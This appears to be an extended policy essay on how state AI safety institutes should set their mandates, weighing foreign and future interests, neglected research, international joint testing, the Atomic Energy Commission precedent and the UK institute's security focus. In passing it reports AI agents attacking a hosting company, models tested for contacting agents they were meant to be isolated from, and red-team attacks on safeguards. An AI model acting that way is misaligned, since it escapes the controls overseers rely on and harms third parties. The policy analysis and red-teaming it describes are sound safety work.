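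A critic might say that Goodin treats nationhood as merely an administrative convenience. Compatriots make laws together and support one another through taxes, and many people think this is itself a reason for loyalty. The objection is strong for pensions and health care, which people fund together over a lifetime, but much weaker for a warning about a dangerous product, because a foreigner can use the warning without taking anything from a British taxpayer.

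### A say for everyone affected

A popular democratic principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) showed that this principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided, and what is decided depends on who takes part. Goodin argued that to avoid this circularity, the principle has to include anyone who might be affected by any option that could come up, which is nearly everybody on Earth. He accepted this result in theory and also considered substitutes for a worldwide vote, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

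A safety body cannot consult eight billion people about its research programme, but it can consider their interests without giving them a vote, as governments do for children. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggested in 2023 that the UK institute might support a "panel of geographically diverse, multidisciplinary experts" to help assess risks. Such a panel could point out dangers that Londoners would overlook, although an expert does not represent Kenyans just because she lives in Nairobi.

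The principle also applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. The government that hosts the developer could stop the release and is responsible for its choice. A safety body that does not study a risk to Brazilians has only failed to help them, which is usually a lesser wrong. The wrong is more serious if the body has found the danger and keeps quiet about it.

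The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti proposed a more workable standard in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compared modern states to families in a crowded block of flats, where what one household does affects the rest. He argued that each state therefore holds its power in trust for humanity as well as for its own people. The duties he drew from this are modest. A government may prefer its own citizens, but it must consider foreigners' interests, give them a hearing, and accommodate them when its own people lose nothing by it.

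If British testers discovered that a model's safeguards failed in Portuguese, Benvenisti's standard would require them to tell the Brazilian government, since a warning would be almost no burden. It would not require a new £5 million study for Brazil's benefit. The standard's weakness is that every warning takes some staff time and may annoy a developer, so a reluctant official could always point to some burden as an excuse. A mandate could address this by making warnings the rule and requiring a named official to record the reason for any exception.

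### People who are not yet born

Future people cannot vote, pay tax or complain. The case for counting them as part of the public is that there may be a great many of them and that some mistakes made now could not be undone later. The founding paper mentions them once, when ministers promise to capture the upsides of AI "for future generations to come".

Counting future generations changes the ranking of risks. A society can recover from a wave of fraud within a few years, but a permanent loss of control would harm every later generation. The more weight an official gives to the future, the more money should go to preventing irreversible harms. This adds to the problem with uncertain estimates in Project A, where a small chance of a very large figure could decide the budget. An advocate who may count billions of unborn people in a project's favor can make almost any rival project look trivial.

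Officials can take the future seriously without such totals. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, so much of the century's risk falls on people who are already residents. A body could set aside some money for work on irreversible harms for their sake alone.

Wales has tried to give future people a place in government through the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015. Welsh public bodies must try to meet present needs without leaving later generations less able to meet their own. The Act requires them to think about the long term, prevent problems and involve the people concerned. An independent commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, but cannot block a decision. Public bodies must publish a response to the recommendations and need a good reason not to follow them.

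The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled it. He cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is unclear how much the Act contributed. The Act does not cover the UK institute, which belongs to the central government, but an AI safety body could create a similar office. Its commissioner could publish each year how much of the research budget went to irreversible risks and ask the director to defend the figure. The director and commissioner would still have to debate how to weigh the interests of living people against those of future generations, because the Act has no formula for doing so.

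### Why safety findings attract too little money

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Safety findings often meet both conditions across borders. Japan can act on a British discovery without making it less useful in Britain. A government can keep a finding secret, but it cannot easily limit the fix to its own country, because developers tend to sell the same model in many countries. When a developer fixes a fault that British testers reported, customers in Lagos usually benefit along with those in London.

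Because much of the benefit of safety research falls abroad, each government has a reason to spend too little on it. A hypothetical project might cost £20 million and avert £300 million of harm worldwide, with about 3% of that benefit, or £9 million, falling in the UK. The Treasury would reject the project if it counted only British benefits, because £9 million is less than half the cost. The worldwide benefits, however, are 15 times the cost.

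| Who pays | Cost to the UK | Benefit to the UK | Net result for the UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The UK alone | £20 million | £9 million | −£11 million |
| Three countries, equally | £6.7 million | £9 million | +£2.3 million |
| Ten countries, equally | £2 million | £9 million | +£7 million |
| Nine other countries | £0 | £9 million | +£9 million |

If ten countries pay £2 million each, the project passes even the purely national test, because the UK gets back £4.50 for every pound it spends. So a minister who cares only about British residents has a strong reason to seek partners. But partners are hard to find because, as the last row shows, the UK does best if the others go ahead without it, and each of them can reason the same way. One remedy is an agreement that nobody pays unless everyone does, since a country that drops out then loses the benefit too.

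If countries split the cost equally at £2 million each, a country gains only if it would suffer at least 0.67% of the harm, which rules out many small and poor states. Charging each country in proportion to its benefit would solve this in theory. The UK would pay £600,000, and every country would receive benefits worth 15 times its payment, but each would have a motive to understate how much it expected to gain.

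The 3% also reflects a choice to measure harm in money. It is roughly the UK's share of the world economy, but the UK has under 1% of the world's population. If the harm were deaths spread evenly across the world's population, the British benefit would be closer to £2.5 million and the ten-way split would barely pass. Measuring harm in money also gives poor people less weight, because the same disaster destroys less money where people have less.

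The UK does not behave quite as this theory predicts. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology claimed to be putting more money into AI safety than any other country. The American centre runs on a fraction of the British institute's budget, although the United States is home to most of the leading developers. This is partly because British ministers expected benefits that other countries could not share, including a "global hub" for research and a stake in an important industry. One country's high spending does not show that the world spends enough, which would be true only if another pound of research prevented less than a pound of harm.

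Some American officials object to sharing on principle, which is a mistake for most safety knowledge. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for a lasting alliance built on American AI, while "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". Withholding is reasonable for chip designs and for test results that would help a rival build a stronger model. But if a Chinese developer copies an American method for stopping chatbots from helping terrorists grow pathogens, Americans are safer. Trump's executive order (Federal Register, 2026) similarly promises an "America First cybersecurity effort", but American hospitals use much of the same software as hospitals abroad, and attackers can reach them from any country that leaves its flaws unfixed.

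### The international network

States have begun to share some of this work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the British announcement linked the network's work to public trust, AI adoption and jobs.

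Members had run three joint tests by July 2025. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages, as described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third was the largest, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. It covered AI agents, which can plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages including Kiswahili and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and several members translated them and checked the results. British, Australian and EU teams ran the cybersecurity tests, and colleagues from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts.

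One agent behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. The best scores in an earlier test of ordinary conversation were about 99%, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. Safeguards worked only slightly better in English overall, and sometimes worse. The AI models that the testers used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about a quarter of the time and were more lenient in most languages. This is a good practical argument for a wide network, because a team needs people who can read Kiswahili to know whether a Kiswahili safeguard works. UK residents who use AI in other languages also benefit.

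The cybersecurity teams also produced a small public good in the economist's sense. They found that agents solved almost no additional tasks when allowed to process twice as much text per task, so others testing similar models can avoid that expense. The organisers warned that stronger models might respond differently.

The network falls well short of serving everyone affected. China, India and the countries of Latin America are not members. The organisers do not list the United States among the participants in the second and third tests. The published results of the third test identify models by letter instead of name, so a bank in Nairobi cannot tell which product leaked more data. The test was meant to improve testing methods, not to compare products, and anonymity may have made cooperation easier, but it leaves the public with little to act on.

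The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice, meant mainly for independent evaluators. The French institute advised colleagues with limited resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, and for whom, though few mandates are that specific.

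### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, shortly after his institute had warned him about the growing risks, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted an international agreement on AI safety. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails:

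1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could provide testing help to governments that have no team of their own, much like supplying the missing doctor in Goodin's hospital. Downing Street did not say which countries could ask for help, who would pay, or which requests would take priority if the institute could not meet them all. Those details will determine whether the institute treats foreigners as part of its public or helps them only when staff have time. The institute is also to publish details of proposed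 international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

The offer also serves British interests. Robert Booth, writing in The Guardian and quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expected Burnham to present Britain as a "powerbroker". This self-interest is no reason to reject the offer, since the worked figures show that a country can help others and itself with the same project. But a government that wants prestige may prefer holding a signing ceremony to paying for tests in Telugu.

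Using the G20 would bring in China, India and Brazil, which the network lacks. It would also put unelected governments in charge of a technology that Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape. Most countries have no G20 seat of their own, although the African Union and the European Union represent many of them.

The United States is the largest obstacle to an international compact. Trump called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme" in September, according to Business Standard, and his administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers before American officials had reviewed them. A compact without the United States could still spread good testing methods and incident reports, but it could do little about the conduct of the companies that build most frontier models.

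### The case for putting one's own public first

Defenders of a national mandate have better arguments than loyalty. Only British voters can remove the ministers who oversee the institute, and British taxpayers fund it with money that could otherwise go to hospitals. Some of its work relies on weapons secrets that no government could responsibly share with every other government. A body that claims to serve humanity may also end up answering to nobody, because there is no world parliament to question its director. If the institute neglected people in Britain, its officials could always point to somebody they had helped abroad. Clayton adds the strategic argument that both known and unknown risks grow when the United States is not in the lead.

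None of these points is enough to justify a purely national mandate. Elections determine who may set the institute's budget and dismiss its leaders, but voters can authorise spending that helps foreigners, as they do with overseas aid. Naming the nation as the beneficiary also does not guarantee that officials will do what its voters want. The Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% preferred stricter guardrails on AI, while Trump had declared that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president.

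Taxpayers can fairly expect value for money, and on shared risks they often get more of it when their country works with others. The need for secrecy can justify withholding a method, but it does not justify withholding a warning. Nor does secrecy consistently favour compatriots, since Kyle promised allies results that his own public would not see. Clayton may be right that American leadership reduces the danger from hostile states, but it does not by itself protect Americans from a fault in an American model they use.

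The worry about accountability is the hardest to answer, and it should shape the mandate. Parliament can hold a body to account for duties to foreigners only if those duties are specific. The mandate could give residents priority whenever a project would help just one country. For risks that countries share, it could require officials to judge projects by their worldwide benefits and seek partners to share the cost. It would also include the duty to warn foreign governments, with its recorded exceptions. Members of Parliament could check whether the body had met these duties without deciding what humanity wants.

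## Choosing research that companies would leave undone

Once its mandate has settled whose interests count, the body has to choose its projects. Developers already do a great deal of safety research, and merely repeating it gives the public no added protection. Public money is best spent on research that people need but companies have little reason to fund.

Commercially driven safety work starts with the harms that lose customers or make headlines. *Brainrot* (2026) reviewed documents that leading American and Chinese AI companies published from 2022 to 2025, and found that discrimination and hate speech had always been among their main safety concerns. It calls addiction and deskilling, in which people lose abilities that they hand over to AI, overlooked harms. A screenshot of a racist answer can spread within hours, whereas a company's accounts don't distinguish a user who can't stop talking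 to a chatbot from a loyal customer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) suggests identifying what companies have neglected by looking at lawsuits, such as those accusing Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

A delay usually hurts a company much more than it hurts the public. A company that holds a product back for a month loses that month's sales and perhaps some customers for good. The public can still use the old version and its rivals, although a delay would matter more if the new model could speed up medical research. A company can also measure its success by counting customers, while a public body has to estimate how much harm it prevented. The public body should count a finding as a success even if it leads people to stop using a product.

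### Why a developer skips a worthwhile test

Suppose a test would cost a developer £50 million and cut the chance of a £10 billion harm by one percentage point. The expected gain to society is 1% of £10 billion, or £100 million, which is twice the cost. But if only 20% of the harm would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost business, the developer's expected gain is £20 million. It would expect to lose £30 million by running the test, so it doesn't run it, even though society could expect to be £50 million better off.

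Economists call the other 80% an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that injures pedestrians as well as its passengers. Another example, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is the use of an AI system to make intimate images of someone who did not consent and may never have touched the product.

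A developer that cares only about money will run a test if its share of the harm is greater than the cost of the test divided by the total expected gain. Here the test costs £50 million and the total expected gain is £100 million, so the threshold is 50%. If the same test cost £5 million, the threshold would be 5%, and the developer would run it without encouragement. So the tests that companies skip tend to be expensive or to address harms that barely affect the company.

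Competition makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Suppose the test also delays the product by a month and costs the developer £60 million in profit. If £50 million of that goes to rivals, society loses only the other £10 million.

| | Society | Developer bearing 20% of the harm | Developer bearing all of the harm |
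|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected harm averted | £100 million | £20 million | £100 million |
| Cost of the test | −£50 million | −£50 million | −£50 million |
| Profit lost through delay | −£10 million | −£60 million | −£60 million |
| Net result | +£40 million | −£90 million | −£10 million |

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm would skip this test. A law requiring every developer to run it would solve the problem, since no rival could profit from the delay. A state AI safety body usually can't impose such a rule, so it can only make testing quicker or cheaper. It can rarely do this at its own expense, because a single £50 million test would use three-quarters of the UK institute's annual budget of £66 million.

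Companies also fail to capture all the benefits of safety research. If one developer spends years finding a way to make models safer, its rivals may be able to copy the method from a published paper. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts too little exploratory safety research, because its upfront costs are high and its benefits spread to everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a supply chain in which one company trains a model and several others build competing products on it. Competition generally pushed the product companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the company that trained the model could spend too little because it was not fully paid for the benefit. This result is theoretical, but it gives a safety body a reason to study the underlying models before the products built on them.

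### What narrows the gap

Liability makes the developer bear a larger share of the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many frontier developers may already be exposed to negligence claims, and that their public commitments to safety standards help to show what reasonable care requires. That gives company lawyers a reason to advise promising less. Victims must also be able to trace their injury to a product, which is difficult when harm is delayed or spread across many people. The harm may also exceed what a developer can pay, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out. A developer worth £4 billion can lose at most 40% of a £10 billion harm, so the £50 million test is still a bad deal for it.

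Insurance turns a remote loss into an annual premium, which an insurer can lower for developers that test properly. But an insurer covers only what the developer might have to pay, so insurance does nothing about the rest of the harm. Insurance may do more for research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that if governments made developers insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, this would in effect force the developers into a joint research venture, but it still considers public grants essential.

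Reputation can close the gap. If the disaster would cost the developer £3.5 billion in lost business on top of the 20%, the test is worth another £35 million to it, for a total of £55 million. The developer then runs the test, assuming no delay. This works only if customers learn whose product was at fault and care enough to leave.

Staff at AI companies may also refuse to release something dangerous, even if it would be profitable. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused some internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, and that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept delay. But OpenAI introduced many of these measures after an embarrassing incident in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also said in *Our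 updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to stay more protective than the rival.

All these pressures are strongest for sudden, spectacular failures that people can trace to one company. A public body should therefore expect to find the most neglected work on slow harms with many causes, where the pressures are weakest.

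### Three questions for each proposal

The UK institute has had a version of this principle from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised in 2023 that it would focus on research that others could not or did not take forward. Its own *Our Research Agenda* favours solutions that are "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". These are sensible aims, but they don't tell an official how to judge a particular proposal. Three questions would help:

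1. Would a company do the work anyway, as well and as soon?
2. Would the result help people outside the companies?
3. Can only a state do it?

A state body can usually only estimate the probability that a company would do a project anyway. Suppose one project would avert £40 million of harm, but there is a 90% chance that a company will do it without the state. The state's expected contribution is then £4 million. If another project would avert £10 million of harm and there is a 10% chance that a company will do it, the state's expected contribution is £9 million. The smaller project is therefore the better use of public money if the two cost the same.

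Officials can't simply ask developers what they plan to do, because a company that says "no" may get the work for free. It is better to look at what companies have done. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They expected companies to have little incentive to pursue three neglected areas:

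- studying models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned
- studying the risks of AI systems interacting with one another
- designing systems that are intrinsically safe, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave.

Such lists go out of date quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its strongest models could contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from, which falls in the second area.

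Company policies are also evidence of what companies would leave undone, though they can mislead. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that the framework gave 21 of them no priority for evaluation. The company gave priority to dangers that were, among other things, measurable and "instantaneous or irremediable", which tends to exclude gradual harms. But OpenAI tested some of its models outside the framework for bias, false statements and other problems, as Coggins and colleagues acknowledge.

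The answer to the third question mostly determines who should do the work. If a project needs weapons secrets or confidential government data, the body's own staff should do it. If a university could do it but lacks the money, a grant is better. A project that fails the third question can still deserve public funding, but one that fails either of the first two probably does not.

### The UK institute's projects

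| Work | Would a company do it anyway? | Would it help outsiders? | Can only a state do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a developer's safeguards | Often | Yes, if the developer fixes the fault | Only where it needs secret knowledge |
| Getting the best performance out of a model | Yes | Indirectly, through better warnings | No |
| Measuring political persuasion | Not reliably | Yes | No |
| Funding alignment research | In part | Yes, if the results are public | No |
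| Building free evaluation tools | For its own use | Yes | No |
| Tracking dependence on AI across society | No | Yes | Nearly, because of the data involved |

The first two kinds of work help developers most directly. When the institute's specialists attack a safeguard, as they did with early versions of Anthropic's system for blocking harmful requests, the company gets expert testing that it might otherwise have to pay for. The public also benefits if they find a fault that would have helped a fraudster, whose victims may not be the company's customers. The case for public testing is weaker when a fault mainly hurts paying customers, for example by leaking their business files, because the company already has a strong reason to find it.

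Research on getting the best performance out of models is harder to judge. Testers need it because a weak attempt may miss a dangerous ability. But the same techniques can make a commercial product more capable. According to the research agenda, the institute's agent ranked third among general-purpose agents on a well-known programming test. The institute should do as much of this research as accurate testing requires, and be wary of sharing the techniques when it warns about the dangers it finds.

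Research on persuasion is a better use of public money. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had already reached its "medium" risk level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It relied instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These may stop some abuse, but they don't measure how persuasive a model is.

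Three months later, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reported three experiments with 76,977 people. Each participant talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and the researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. Tailoring the argument to the individual shifted opinions by less than one additional percentage point. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and telling them to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate. With the right training, a small model that anyone could download matched or beat much larger ones.

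The findings suggest that an election regulator should worry less about secret psychological profiles and more about who is training models to persuade, including people with small budgets. A propagandist can learn from the findings too. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* also cautions that people may not choose to have such long political conversations outside an experiment. Universities were partners in the study and could have led it, so a grant might have worked as well.

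Developers have a commercial reason to fund research that makes models follow instructions, because nobody will buy a model that doesn't. They have less reason to fund mathematical theory that may take many years to produce anything useful. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists over £27 million in grants to more than 60 projects. Its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, as well as governments and charities. These companies evidently value the work, but they might not have funded it alone, since each benefits from research the others pay for. But the programme also offers venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". Any such project that receives public money should have to publish its method, or the public may have to pay to use a method it already paid to develop.

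The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund seeks research that, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is almost exactly the first question. Applicants will naturally say their research qualifies, so the institute could check by following the projects it turned down. If most of them find money elsewhere, the fund is probably paying for work that would have happened anyway. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn the institute against becoming a research funder at all, because it must not overstretch its technical staff. That is a good reason to limit the time staff spend advising grant holders, but doing more of the research in-house would stretch them further.

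Inspect, the institute's free testing software, is a public good that other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. A developer would build such a tool for itself but has little reason to give it to its critics. Some of the institute's measurements are public goods too. It found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to seven months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital could use that gap to estimate how long it has to prepare before open-weight models match the cyber abilities of today's closed ones.

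No one but the institute is likely to track how society as a whole comes to depend on AI. Its research agenda includes studying overreliance on AI, unstable markets and changes in employment through data, interviews and field observations. A developer can study its own users, but it has little interest in harms that result from all companies' products combined, and rivals would hesitate to share their data with it. When money is short, the institute should protect this work first, even though it will rarely produce results as impressive as showing that a safeguard can be broken.

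### The Atomic Energy Commission

A body that has to promote an industry as well as study its dangers will find these choices harder. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors and required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage them and to protect public health and safety. This seemed reasonable at the time, since the commission's laboratories had much of the country's nuclear expertise and there was hardly any industry to regulate.

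In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Companies would not build reactors without some protection, so in the same year Congress limited compensation for an accident to $560 million, which meant victims could recover at most 8% of the estimated damage. Private insurers would provide $60 million, less than 1% of the damage, and the government would pay the other $500 million. The law therefore allowed the externality problem, because most of the cost of a severe accident would fall on victims and taxpayers. When researchers updated the study in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, the results were much worse, and the commission did not release them until 1973.

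The double mandate also affected research. The division that developed new reactors controlled much of the safety research, and its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it used. Safety research on the reactors that electricity companies were buying fell behind. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the model reactor core as expected. At long public hearings that began in 1972, experts from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted its cooling rules.

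Critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not police an industry it was trying to build. In October 1974 Congress voted to abolish it, and in January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over development. Congress acted partly because of the criticism and partly because the White House wanted an agency devoted to new energy sources after the 1973 oil crisis. The split therefore also appealed to people who wanted more nuclear power.

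Congress gave the new regulator its own research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters for evidence. This separation is the most useful precedent for AI. It ended an arrangement in which the same officials could cut a safety study's funding to pay for a new product. The split did not make nuclear power safe by itself, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed, and critics kept accusing the regulator of being too close to the industry.

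A state AI safety body does not issue licences, so a double mandate would instead harm its research. Staff might leave a study off the research agenda or soften a finding, and outsiders would find this much harder to spot than a badly run power station.

### Growth and adoption in the British and American mandates

The founders of the UK institute made a similar split. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, also looked for new uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen the country's AI industry. Ministers kept those tasks in the department and gave the institute only the safety work. They still hoped that safety would lead to adoption, and the institute now uses the same language. Its research agenda opens with economic growth, public services and living standards, before it mentions any risk.

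The American centre's tasks include promoting the industry. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he said that it would evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while keeping the systems secure. It is also supposed to oppose foreign regulation, which makes it something of an advocate for the companies. Suppose officials found a serious fault in an American model just as a foreign government was considering restrictions on it. A British tester would have a clear duty to report the fault, even if a minister might be disappointed, but for an American tester, reporting it could conflict with the centre's own tasks.

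British ministers would reply that there is no conflict, because people adopt technology they trust. When the UK government launched the Challenge Fund, it said tackling the risks would boost public trust and help remove barriers to adoption. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) makes much the same case for independent checks on AI products.

Safety and sales improve together when the buyer would suffer the harm and can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A hospital choosing software to read scans wants to know how often each product misses a tumour. If a public test reliably measures this, the hospital can buy the better product.

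The argument fails when a product harms people other than its customers. Customers may be happy with a voice-cloning product that criminals use to rob pensioners, and making it safer could even reduce sales. The argument also fails when it is easier to reassure people than to make products safe. A government that wants adoption needs people to believe that products are safe, and an advertising campaign may persuade them sooner than research would. Safety and adoption can also conflict in the short term. Honest findings may build trust over twenty years, but a bad result can reduce adoption this year, and few ministers stay in a post long enough to see the benefit.

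A mandate can still mention adoption if it limits this to products that deserve trust and requires the body to report serious faults even when this reduces sales. The body should not have a target for adoption, investment or jobs.

### The proposal for a British assurance industry

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the UK institute should "anchor" a domestic AI assurance industry, made up of companies that check AI systems for buyers and developers. The institute would develop Inspect into a standard tool, making it cheaper for new companies to enter the market. It would also help set requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, where they think some uses will need British assurance firms. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies that met the requirements, which would also help them win private contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that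 this goes beyond the institute's present remit and needs a deliberate political decision.

The institute already has a small part in the government's plans for the industry. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the institute and the National Physical Laboratory lead the work on innovation and measurement. The industry has about 524 firms and more than 12,000 workers, but forecasts of its growth vary too much for any one of them to justify widening the institute's mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, while Pinsent Masons' *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth* reports a projection of £6.5 billion by 2035.

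The public could gain a lot from the proposal, because the institute refuses to certify products as safe and could never check every chatbot that a school or council might buy. A good assurance industry could check them for those buyers. Common tests and tools also do well on the first two questions, because every firm would benefit from them and no single firm has much reason to pay for them.

Helping British firms win business is a different kind of task. If ministers judged the institute by the industry's growth, the institute would have a reason to write requirements that British firms could easily meet, and to keep quiet if those firms' checks were poor. Buyers would then be paying for checks that gave them false confidence. A rule that only British firms may check certain systems could also exclude a better foreign firm, although the need for secrecy might sometimes justify such a rule.

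The proposal already gives certification to a separate organisation, and promotion should also go elsewhere, perhaps to the ministry responsible for business. The institute could then write the tests, retest a sample of the products that assurance companies had approved, and publish how often each company missed a serious fault. Some British firms would dislike that, but no assurance company is likely to pay for a study of its own mistakes, so the work would easily pass the first question.

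## How much room to give national security

Only a state can run tests that depend on weapons secrets, so national security clearly belongs in the work of a state AI safety body. It is harder to decide whether security should be one subject among several or the body's whole purpose. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from the names of their bodies, and both invoked national security when they did so.

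### What the framing changes

Suppose a chatbot writes working malware for anyone who claims to be a security researcher, and gives worse advice about debt to people who write poor English. Most definitions of the public interest would give some weight to both faults. An official who sees AI safety as a matter of national security will treat the malware as urgent and may never order the test that would reveal the bad advice.

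The framing also affects whom officials regard as the threat. In the malware case, the threat is the criminal or foreign state that might use the malware, and the developer becomes an ally against them. The debt case has no attacker, and the people responsible are the developer and perhaps a bank that put the chatbot on its website. The findings would also go to different people. Officials with security clearance would read the malware results and discuss them with the Home Office or the intelligence agencies. A consumer regulator would normally deal with the debt advice, and might warn the bank's customers.

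In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that the phrase "national security" could make almost any policy sound attractive. He defined security as the absence of threats to "acquired values", meaning things a nation already has and wants to keep, such as its independence. A nation can have more or less security, as it can have more or less wealth, and usually has to give up something else to get more. So a minister who says that national security requires a measure still has to explain what the measure protects, against whom, and what the nation would give up for it. Wolfers also distinguished the absence of threats from the absence of fear, since the public may feel safe because nobody has told them what the testers found.

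In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked what people achieve by calling something a security matter. In their theory of securitisation, a speaker in authority declares that something precious, such as a state or a way of life, faces a threat to its existence, and claims the right to take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees, and the issue then leaves ordinary politics, in which people argue in public over rules and budgets. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, but accepted that security language can sometimes be the best way to get something done.

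In January 2000 the UN Security Council debated AIDS as a threat to peace and security, its first such debate on a health issue. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe thought the security label could bring attention and money, but feared it would also give armed forces and intelligence agencies more control over the response. Governments might then treat soldiers first and regard people with HIV as a danger to be contained.

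### The British renaming

Ten days after the UK institute changed its name, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months.

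Kyle added that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would handle those through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. As he described them, neither programme involved testing frontier models before release, so the people assigned to bias and freedom of speech did not have the institute's access to those models.

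The letter also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as an early subject. To test for criminal misuse, the AI Security Institute wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and put them to a range of models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, unsubstantial help or substantial help. As of May 2025, each test was a single text question, so the tests could miss a fraudster who got help in small steps.

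Kyle kept loss of control in the security mandate, though he could easily have omitted it, since it involves no hostile person. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the country could not safely ignore these risks.

He also claimed that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no survey or consultation. Many people probably do expect a government laboratory to put weapons risks first, but that doesn't mean they wanted it to stop studying bias.

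In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI, a risk that should matter even to a minister who cares only about adoption.

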